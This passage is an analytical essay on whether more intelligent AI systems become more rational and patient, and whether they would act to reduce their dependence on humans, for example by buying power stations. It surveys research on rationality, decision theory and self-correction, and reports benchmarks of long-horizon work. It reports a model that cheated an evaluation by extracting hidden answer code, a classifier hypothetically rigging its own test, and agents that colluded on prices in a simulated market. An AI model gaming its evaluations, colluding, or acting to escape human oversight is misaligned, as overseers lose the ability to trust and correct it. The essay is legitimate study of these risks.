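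The design of the experiments explains part of this pattern. In a typical framing study, one group reads that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, and another group reads that 400 of the 600 will die. Each person sees only one version and so gets no hint that the wording might matter. Stanovich and West say that several of the classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in such experiments. An intelligent person may not notice an error that they could correct.

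Stanovich and West estimate that scores on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Much of this research used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this usually makes correlations smaller. Stanovich and West reply that even after correcting for this, the correlations are low enough that a person's intelligence and rationality can differ widely.

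A more recent study, *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021), found a stronger link, with a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and general intelligence. The 331 participants, who had a wide range of ability, took ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention, and four tests of rationality. The statistical method estimates what several tests have in common, which removes much of the random error in any single test. The rationality tests covered only a few biases, though, and a common ability explained performance on some of those tests but not all.

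Burgoyne and colleagues also found that attention control accounted for part of the link between reasoning ability and rationality. Psychologists measure attention control with tasks such as looking away from a flickering asterisk when the natural response is to look at it. Someone who answers 5 pence for the ball has to suppress the answer 10 pence in a similar way. But practice may make this effort unnecessary. They cite an experiment in which people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to get reasoning problems right with their first, intuitive answer.

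### Intelligence and patience

An AI with a distant goal also needs patience. Psychologists measure patience in people by offering a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Why Delaying Gratification is Smart*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of $1,000 now or $4,000 in ten years. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and discounts it at a constant yearly rate would wait only if they valued a dollar a year from now at more than about 87 cents today.

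*Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 26 results from 24 studies. More intelligent people discounted future rewards less, with an average correlation of −0.23. The link was weaker in studies where chance decided whether participants received the reward they chose. It did not depend on the type of intelligence test or the way researchers measured discounting. Shamosh and Gray found no sign that journals had favoured studies with positive results.

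Patience and rationality are not the same, however. Stanovich and West count giving too much weight to short-term rewards, at the expense of long-term well-being, as a failure of instrumental rationality. That is reasonable for a person who later regrets spending their savings. But someone who takes the $1,000 because the rent is due, or because they doubt anyone will pay them in ten years, may be choosing well. In Bostrom's terms, the impatient AI that chose not to build repair robots also made no mistake, because it cared little about the distant future.

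### From people to AI

A modest correlation describes a tendency across many people, and says little about any one of them. If both traits follow a bell curve and have a simple straight-line relationship, we can calculate how often intelligence and the other trait would come apart:

| Correlation | Chance that the more intelligent of two random people also has more of the other trait | Chance that someone with an IQ of 130 has less of it than average |
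|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | 34% |
| 0.23 (patience) | 57% | 32% |
| 0.35 | 61% | 23% |
| 0.54 (rationality, Burgoyne and colleagues) | 68% | 10% |

So about a third of people with an IQ of 130 would be less patient than average. If we knew only that an AI resembled a very intelligent person, we could not safely conclude that it would plan for the long term.

It would be equally unsafe to conclude that a superintelligence would be no more patient than we are. Suppose an AI's intelligence were ten standard deviations above the human average (an IQ of 130 is two above) and the linear relationship between intelligence and patience held that far. Even with a correlation as weak as 0.23, we would expect the AI to be 2.3 standard deviations more patient than the average person, or more patient than about 99% of people. But nobody has data from that far beyond the human range, and the relationship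 could be stronger or weaker there.

The difference between students and the general population is a reason to think the human studies understate the link. If correlations grow as the range of ability widens, they might be higher still across a range that included superintelligent AIs. An AI might also easily avoid some errors, for example by running a short program to calculate probabilities.

However, the human studies could also overstate the link. In people, mental abilities tend to be correlated, and Stanovich and West say that psychologists rarely find one unrelated to general intelligence. This pattern doesn't hold for machines. Legg and Hutter observe that arithmetic and memory tasks, which people once considered hallmarks of intelligence, are trivial for a computer, and that brute-force search works well in chess. A score that indicates good judgement in a person therefore might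 not indicate it in a machine.

In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues examined whether working memory and brain activity could explain the link between intelligence and patience in people. If the link comes from the way human brains work, an AI might lack it or have a different one. Direct tests of AI models are therefore better evidence than extrapolation from people.

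### Müller and Cannon's charge

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a similar confusion about intelligence undermines the usual case that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

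Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. When people imagine an AI escaping human control, they have in mind general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. An agent with general intelligence could also reflect on its goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was worth doing and stop, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

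Müller and Cannon consider whether instrumental intelligence alone could make an AI dangerous. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about anything beyond the board, including what its own hardware needs. To become a threat, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. People often think beyond the game in this way, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning. Müller and Cannon argue that once a system can reason this broadly, it is arbitrary to assume that it would stop before asking whether its goal was any good.

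Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the standard account, it can realise, like Omohundro's chess robot, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, yet it apparently cannot realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon still say that powerful instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and that their own argument could be wrong.

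In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He points out that being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", and the killings would not affect its wins, it would correctly conclude that they were not bad. Greater intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that they were bad, just as it would make it less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

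Häggström also explains why an AI that reflected on its goal would usually keep it. The AI would judge any new goal by its present one. An AI whose goal was to produce paperclips would switch to preserving ecosystems only if that would produce more paperclips, which it nearly always wouldn't. He allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI switched, and promise to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first AI would then change its goal because that would result in more paperclips.

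This reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to follow. Häggström doubts that all of this is true, but accepts that the possibility lowers the risk.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung makes a related reply to Müller and Cannon. He accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, but says it might have no motive to change them. It could write excellent papers on ethics and not care about their conclusions. As evidence, he also cites reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding what it does. Developers can use it to train a system towards more or less any reward, and some systems have become very good at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles instead of playing as intended.

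Häggström and Dung have the better argument about an AI with one clear and fixed final goal, but real AIs may not have such a goal. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they are unclear about what their final goals are. An AI whose training had left it with vague or conflicting goals might also revise them by reflecting on them.

### What this means for dependence

The argument about dependence does not require the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence that reflected on its goals and decided that curing diseases was the best thing it could do might have as much reason to buy a power station as one that wanted to make paperclips. Reflection could also lead it to accept some kinds of dependence. If it concluded that people ought to be able to switch off a powerful AI, it would have a moral reason to let them keep that ability, even if doing so put its work at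 risk.

Müller and Cannon's point about the chess program is more relevant, because an AI that never looked beyond its task would overlook its dependence on humans. If asked, a superintelligence could surely work out that it needs power, but it is less certain that it would consider the matter unprompted and then act.

Häggström's definition of a goal seems to settle the part about acting. In his view, an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve, so he rules out an AI that revises its goals but fails to act on them. If the AI with the probe saw that it would probably lose power before year fifty, knew an easy way to prevent this, and did nothing, Häggström would have to say that it did not really have the goal of analysing the pictures. He could not say that it wanted them but was too irrational to prepare for them. This protects the fifth premise, but it makes the first premise, that the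 AI has a lasting goal, harder to establish, because its developers could no longer infer the goal from their instructions or from what the AI said it wanted.

An argument about dependence can also use "intelligence" in two different senses. Someone might predict that AI will soon be superintelligent because it already beats most people at mathematics and programming. They might then conclude that it will plan its way out of needing humans because superintelligent agents are good at serving their goals. The prediction is based on how well AIs solve problems that people set them, but the conclusion also requires evidence that they choose well over long periods when nobody has set them a problem.

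## Whether an imperfectly rational AI would correct itself

An AI that solved set problems brilliantly but managed its own affairs badly might notice its bad planning and fix it, especially if it could rewrite its own software. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger gave the name "convergent rationality" to the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent. If he had found good reason to believe this, we could expect the fifth premise of the argument about dependence, that the AI searches widely and acts on what it finds, to hold for almost any sufficiently capable AI with a goal, whatever flaws it started with. But Krueger doubts the strongest version of the idea.

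### A learner that leaves the test alone

Krueger's example is a program that learns to classify things from labelled examples. Suppose it sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to classify, so better predictions alone will never bring its accuracy to 100%. But if the test contained only photographs of cats, the program could score 100% by always answering "cat". An agent that wanted the highest possible accuracy would therefore try to change the test. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they can. When a reader asked for an example, he cited unpublished work and a similar experiment with short-sighted systems trained by reward.

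We could say that the program never had the goal of high accuracy, since its designers built it only to adjust its predictions. Krueger accepts that description, but says we can also call the program irrational for overlooking a strategy that would work. A strong version of convergent rationality then predicts that, with enough computing power and training pressure, the program would begin to change the test. It also predicts that an AI trained only to analyse pictures would eventually start looking after its electricity supply.

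Krueger suspects that more computing power and data make AI systems more intelligent but not necessarily more rational. He sees rationality as largely a design choice, because engineers can build an AI that looks only a short way ahead or reasons from a fixed and faulty model of its surroundings. However, such limits can fail in unexpected ways. He recalled an agent without a memory that learned to store information in its surroundings, and a reader remembered a simulated robot that used the position of its arms for the same purpose. Neither could find the original report at the time.

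### Why an AI might want to be rational

Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would remove its own irrationality because irrationality wastes resources. His simplest case is an agent with circular preferences. It prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Memphis and will pay $1 for any move to a city it likes better:

1. It prefers Chicago to Memphis, so it pays $1 and goes to Chicago.
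2. It prefers New York to Chicago, so it pays $1 and goes to New York.
3. It prefers Memphis to New York, so it pays $1 and goes back to Memphis.

The agent is back where it began with $3 less. It approved of every step, and it will repeat the cycle until its money runs out. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. A dishonest travel agent could profit from these preferences, but even without being exploited, the traveler could spend all its money on fuel. If the AI with the probe had preferences like these about three electricity companies, it could spend its whole budget for spare chips on switching between them.

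Competition removes some irrational behaviour from people and companies, because rivals profit from it. But Omohundro points out that evolution fixes only the faults that something is currently exploiting. People therefore choose well in situations their ancestors often met, and make systematic mistakes in new ones. An AI that could inspect its own program could look for every weakness that might ever matter, before a rival found it, and remove those that did not take too many resources to fix. He expects this process to lead towards an agent that maximises expected utility. For example, an AI that preferred city A to B, B to C and C to A could instead give each city a number and prefer the one with the higher number. This would rule out circular preferences, because three numbers cannot each be larger than the next all the way round.

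The condition about expense allows a lot of irrationality. Omohundro calls reasoning well with limited computing power "the central practical question", and even a superintelligence could not calculate the exact expected utility of every action, so it would have to keep some shortcuts. For example, ignoring everything more than twenty years away might save a lot of computing and do no harm on most tasks. The AI with the probe would have good reason to remove that shortcut, but only if it noticed that the shortcut made it ignore the year its goal depended on.

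### The agent that thinks 51 is prime

Self-correction might even remove an error that the AI cannot see. In the discussion of Krueger's essay, a commenter called dxu imagined an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers have made it assign a probability of 1 to 51 being prime, so no evidence can change its mind. If the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in this belief, because it thinks any intelligent system will work out that 51 is prime without help. The successor instead finds that 51 is 3 × 17.

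An AI designed to be certain that its electricity company could never go bankrupt might correct itself in the same way. It would see no need to build this certainty into a successor, so the successor would judge the risk of bankruptcy from the company's accounts.

This route could fail, though, if the old agent tested its successor by asking about 51. It would mistake the correct answer for a fault, and might then change the successor until it gave the wrong one. The error disappears only if the old agent doesn't check, or has already handed over control.

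Dxu adds a case in which an agent removes a preference. A machine that wants paperclips also intensely dislikes having one long string of random characters appear on paper. Hardly anyone would print that string except to threaten a machine known to hate it. The dislike therefore makes the string more likely to be printed, and the machine does better to build a successor without that dislike. Few preferences are self-defeating in this way, so an agent that improved itself would normally keep its preferences.

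### What the theorems require

Writers on AI risk have often claimed that mathematical "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility can end up worse off, by its own standards, than it could have been. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists.

The result these writers cite most often is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. It says that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

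- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

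The theorem doesn't involve money pumps or any other losses. Thornley finds the same gap in the other theorems that writers cite. Some concern only an agent's beliefs, and one that does concern losses assumes completeness and transitivity. He traces the mistake to Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which tried to derive the expected utility theorem from the avoidance of losses but overlooked completeness.

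An agent can fail to prefer either of two things without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent would choose the egg if a dollar were added to it, but many people would find the choice just as hard. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one does not meet the completeness condition.

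Omohundro defends completeness by arguing that an AI may have to choose between any two outcomes, so it must be able to compare them. But an agent that cannot compare two outcomes can still pick one arbitrarily, so its choice does not show that it ranks them.

A gap can also lose an agent money. Suppose it owns the egg and a dollar, and somebody offers to swap them for the album. It has no preference either way, so it may accept. If somebody then offers to swap the album for the egg alone, it may accept for the same reason, and it ends up with the egg but without the dollar. Unlike the traveller with circular preferences, however, it doesn't prefer to make either trade. Thornley says it can protect itself by never choosing anything that it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse to take the egg alone. He shows that an agent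 can always follow this rule without acting against any preference if it knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive preferences, so such an agent doesn't need to close the gap.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem of his own. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y. Suppose nobody can take it round a loop and leave it poorer, so that its payments round any loop add up to zero or less. If it would pay $1 to move from x to y and $1 to move from y to z, then:

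A(x, y) + A(y, z) + A(z, x) ≤ 0, so A(z, x) ≤ −2

The agent would need at least $2 to go back to x, so it has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah agreed that completeness is open to doubt, and said his theorem assumes it by giving the agent a price for every move. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or only left out an assumption.

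Thornley's objection matters for an AI with more than one aim, though it leaves intact the case for repairing circular preferences. Suppose the AI with the probe also cares about people being able to overrule it. A private power station would raise its chance of analysing the pictures but make the AI harder to overrule. The AI might have a gap between buying the station and going without, meaning that it prefers neither and might still prefer neither if the station were slightly better. It could then choose either option, and self-correction would not push it towards one or the other.

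### Behaviour that fits any utility function

Even an AI that does maximise expected utility might not pursue anything we would recognise as a goal. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah shows that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

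A robot that only twitches gets the highest possible score on this function, because it always does what it does. We cannot money-pump it either, since it makes no trades. Shah thinks such a robot could in principle be intelligent, because some part of it might predict the future very accurately without affecting how it moves. He grants that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the robot's intelligence.

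So if the AI with the probe foresaw a power failure and did nothing, we could still describe it as maximising expected utility, using a utility function that rewards doing nothing. Shah notes that Omohundro starts from an AI that already has goals. Omohundro's reasoning supports the fifth premise of the argument about dependence for an AI that already satisfies the first.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah looks only at behaviour. For example, two couples may both be sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and when they resolve it they will probably drive off. Similarly, an AI that did nothing about its power supply might be content to do nothing,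 or it might have motives that block one another.

Grace also describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. If the assistant really wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, even though we could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal.

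Grace expects an AI that reforms itself to end up much as it was, with less internal conflict. If it used to trade one red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. Because it no longer works against itself, it will also tend to get more of what it wants. Shah showed that an AI could twitch and still be consistent, but Grace argues that an AI that starts out wanting ordinary things is very unlikely to end up that way. Her argument assumes the AI has something like preferences and can notice and repair a conflict between them.

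### Limits an AI may not cross by improving itself

Krueger suggests that an imperfect AI may stop becoming more rational at some point, however long it keeps trying to improve itself. He compares this to counting. If we start from 0 and keep adding 1, we can reach any whole number, but we never reach ω, the first infinite number in the theory of ordinals. To get to ω + 1 by adding 1, we would have to start at ω.

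A dispute about decision theory provides a possible example. Suppose a very reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that an agent will leave $1,000 that is lying in the open. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action can still cause. The box is already full or empty, so the agent takes the $1,000 as well, and usually finds the box empty. If this agent could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would become one that leaves the $1,000. Dxu counts this as self-correction. But if the predictor made its prediction last year, the agent cannot change what is in the box by rewriting itself today, so by its own reasoning it has nothing to gain. Krueger therefore thinks it can never fully become the kind of agent that would have left the money all along. Some philosophers would say that the agent has nothing to correct, because they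 think taking the $1,000 is rational.

AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, so it could never decide to fix that fault, whereas an AI with a poor model of its own hardware could improve the model. So whether self-correction would make an AI aware that it needs people depends on whether it starts with some idea, however crude, that it is a machine.

### Consistent but short-sighted

Impatience is different from these faults because an agent can be extremely impatient and perfectly consistent. Suppose an agent can have 100 units of value in year 5 or 150 in year 6. The table shows how much three agents value each option, both today and when year 5 arrives. One agent divides value by 1 plus the delay in years, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. The other two apply a constant discount factor for each year of delay.

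| Agent | Today: 100 in year 5 | Today: 150 in year 6 | In year 5: 100 at once | In year 5: 150 a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 1 + delay | 16.7 | 21.4 | 100 | 75 |
| γ = 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 100 | 75 |
| γ = 0.9 | 59.0 | 79.7 | 100 | 135 |

Today the hyperbolic agent prefers the 150, but in year 5 it will prefer the 100, even though it has learned nothing new. A trader could exploit this reversal. If the agent held a claim to the 100, it would pay up to 4.8 units today to exchange it for the 150, and in year 5 it would pay again to switch back to the 100. An agent that foresaw this would want to prevent it, either by signing a binding contract or by rewriting itself to keep today's preference.

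The agent with γ = 0.5 prefers the 100 at both times. Others can profit from its impatience, since in year 5 it would sell a claim to the 150 for 76. But the claim is worth only 75 to it then, so it gains by its own standards. It is consistent but short-sighted, and it has no reason of its own to become more patient. If it rewrote itself to have γ = 0.9, its successor would wait for the 150, which the original considers the worse choice.

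These differences affect whether an AI would reduce its dependence on people. In the earlier example, building repair robots required a sacrifice of 4 units and brought a benefit of 10 in year 50. Suppose the AI could build the robots in year 25 and still get the same benefit in year 50. Today, the hyperbolic agent favors this plan, because it values the sacrifice at 0.15 and the benefit at 0.20. In year 25, it values the sacrifice at 4 and the benefit at 0.38, so it cancels the plan. If it could bind itself today, it would build the robots. The agent with γ = 0.9 rejects the plan both today and in year 25, however well it can rewrite itself.

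Self-correction can therefore stop an AI from abandoning its plans, but it protects only the plans the AI has when it makes the correction. A commenter on Krueger's essay gives the extreme case of an agent that always cares only about the coming hour. This agent would build a successor that cares only about the first hour after the successor's creation. The original agent's concern would have moved forward with time, but the successor would still care only about that first hour after it had passed. The commenter imagines that aeons later the successor has taken over the universe and put all its resources into time travel and into worrying that its clock is wrong. Krueger replied that an agent that considered only its present decision would not build a successor at all, except by accident.

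### Selection by developers and markets

An AI could also become more rational without wanting to, because developers keep the systems that achieve more and discard the rest. Grace counts this, along with competition between AIs, as a separate source of pressure towards consistency. Training that scores a system on its results has a similar effect, since a version that wastes less effort will usually score higher and be favoured. The AI doesn't need to see its own faults for this to happen, so Krueger thinks random changes and selection could take AI systems past limits that self-improvement would never cross.

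This pressure can correct some faults that an AI would not correct itself. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. It is consistent in its way, and has no more reason to change than Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to fix or replace it. Similarly, a company with a fifty-year project would have a reason to replace an AI that was consistently too impatient to prepare for year fifty.

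Krueger thinks people's incentives to build goal-directed AIs are a larger source of risk than convergent rationality. One reader of his essay added that even if some people agreed not to build such AIs, it would be hard to stop everyone else from ever doing so. Shah pointed out that people can build useful systems that aren't goal-directed, such as Google Maps. But another reader thought that once such technology was powerful enough, somebody would use it to make an agent.

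Developers might also produce a goal-directed AI by accident. Training selects any program that performs a task well, and if the task is complicated enough, the easiest such program to find might contain a process that pursues its own goals. Krueger thinks this is broadly right. The AI would then have goals that nobody chose, and these might extend further into the future than the task did.

But selection rewards only what developers measure. If the learner that could change its test filled it with cats, developers who looked only at the score would favour it, but those who checked how well it sorted new photographs would throw it out. Nobody can watch an AI for fifty years before deciding whether to keep it, so developers will mostly judge AIs on work that takes hours or months. Selecting on such work could remove wasteful habits while barely changing an AI's attitude to distant events.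 Some developers might also limit an AI's foresight on purpose. A company that found its AI quietly buying power stations might discard it for the kind of planning that the argument about dependence predicts.

Grace says nobody knows how strong these pressures are. People have not become consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, and many still overvalue certainty in ways expected utility theory rules out. She warns against reading too much into this, since computers have quickly done things that took people a very long time, and a machine may be easier to repair than a brain.

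An AI might not need to become much more rational to reduce its dependence on humans. Krueger thinks AIs could have many human biases and still be capable enough to outcompete people. A superintelligence that kept investing in failing projects and overestimated the accuracy of its forecasts could still see that it needed electricity and buy a power station.

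## Whether intelligence brings far-sighted planning

An AI could buy a power station without looking far ahead, because the station would protect it against a power cut next month as well as one in thirty years. Keeping a receiver and a data centre working until year fifty is harder, because the AI with the probe would have to carry out a very long project without ruining it, predict which preparations will still help decades later, and care enough about year fifty to make them.

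People often manage one of these without the others. A climate scientist may predict the temperature in 2080 and save nothing for her retirement. A man may worry about his grandchildren's old age but not know what would help them. An engineer may keep a railway running for forty years by fixing whatever broke that week. In the argument about dependence, caring about distant events belongs to the first premise, that the AI has a lasting goal. Prediction and the ability to carry out a long project belong to the fifth premise, that the AI finds a way to depend less on people and acts on it.

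### How errors compound

Suppose every step of a project has to go right, and an AI gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability of each step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 10,000 steps |
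|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 90% |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of project the AI can complete. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it would let the AI complete projects about ten times as long. AI can therefore improve slowly on short tests while improving quickly on long tasks.

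The formula assumes that the AI never repairs a mistake. If an AI with 99% reliability repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm, only one step in a thousand ends the project, so it gets as far as an AI with 99.9% reliability.

Repair matters even more for upkeep, where failures are acceptable as long as somebody fixes them. Suppose the probe's receiver has a 1% chance of breaking down each week it works, and a robot has a 20% chance each week of fixing it when it is broken. Breakdowns and repairs eventually balance, so the receiver works in about 95% of weeks (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01)), in year fifty as much as in year two. Without repairs, its chance of lasting fifty years would be about one in 220 billion. With repairs, only the risk of a fault that nobody can fix builds up over time. If one breakdown in a thousand destroys the receiver permanently, the chance of losing it within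 fifty years is about 2.5%.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave like the formula. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the accuracy of even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the model became less reliable as it went on.

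The growing length of the text was partly responsible. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the earlier turns. When every answer in the record was correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But the more wrong answers the researchers put into the record, the more mistakes the models made afterwards. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models which have learned to continue a text in the most likely way will follow a record full of errors with another error. An AI with this flaw might run its data centre worse and worse as its log of past mistakes grew.

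Training the models to reason before answering removed the effect. The versions of Qwen3 trained this way were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all right or all wrong. Making the models bigger did not remove the effect, and telling them to check their answers did not fully remove it. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

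These models are from 2025, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real work involves many possible actions and more than one good plan. But their results undermine the simple argument that small errors must ruin every long project. The outcome depends on how reliable each step is and whether the AI notices its mistakes while it can still undo them.

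### From hours to years

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses more realistic work. It pays professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time a person needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

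*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how quickly the horizon has grown. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

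METR added harder tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

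A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, which is fifty times as long. At that rate of doubling, models would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months, and tasks equal to fifty years of one person's work in under three and a half years.

That calculation deserves little trust, because the data cover only the first week or so and are noisy even there. Lee points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cheating also complicates the measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Krueger's picture classifier never tried to change its test, but that result clearly does not generalize to every AI system.

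A success rate of 50% is also low for a project with several parts. If an AI had to complete ten tasks in a row to end its dependence, with a 50% chance at each, it would succeed once in 1,024 attempts. If it noticed every failure and could try each task up to five times, with a new 50% chance each time, it would complete all ten 73% of the time. Retries may help less than this, however, because an AI may fail at some tasks every time. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it puts at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third.

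The kind of task matters too. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so artificial that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task, none involves other agents, few make the model economise on a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. An AI that tried to replace its technicians and its electricity company would have a limited supply of chips and would have to deal with people who had their own plans. It could not reverse some of its mistakes, and nobody would score its work.

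Results from inside AI companies support part of this criticism. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that real work is much messier than the benchmark and that AI can do far less of it. But in March the figures were 23% and 13%, so performance on real work was also improving fast.

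Models are weakest at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that wanted to protect a fifty-year project would need such judgement to decide which of many possible dangers to attend to, and it might wait decades to learn whether it had chosen well.

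But a project that lasts fifty years need not be a fifty-year task in METR's sense. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the upkeep of a data centre is similar: a robot that can replace a fan today can replace another in year forty. The change from human to robot upkeep does require a long horizon, because one decision about a chip supplier affects many others. An AI could need a horizon of months or years to make that change, but a horizon of only hours to maintain the result.

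### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a benchmark in which an agent has to manage one undertaking for a long time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and bargains with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Each model's score is its average over five such years. A slide from Andon Labs, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for this benchmark and 175 or fewer for each of the others it compares.

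In the original version, every model had some runs that failed. An agent would, for example, wrongly believe that an order had arrived, then keep repeating the same steps or give up. The Decoder reports that the models rarely recovered. An AI with this problem could fail at a fifty-year project because of one such mistake.

Later models have kept a business going under harder conditions. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competition in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. They began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

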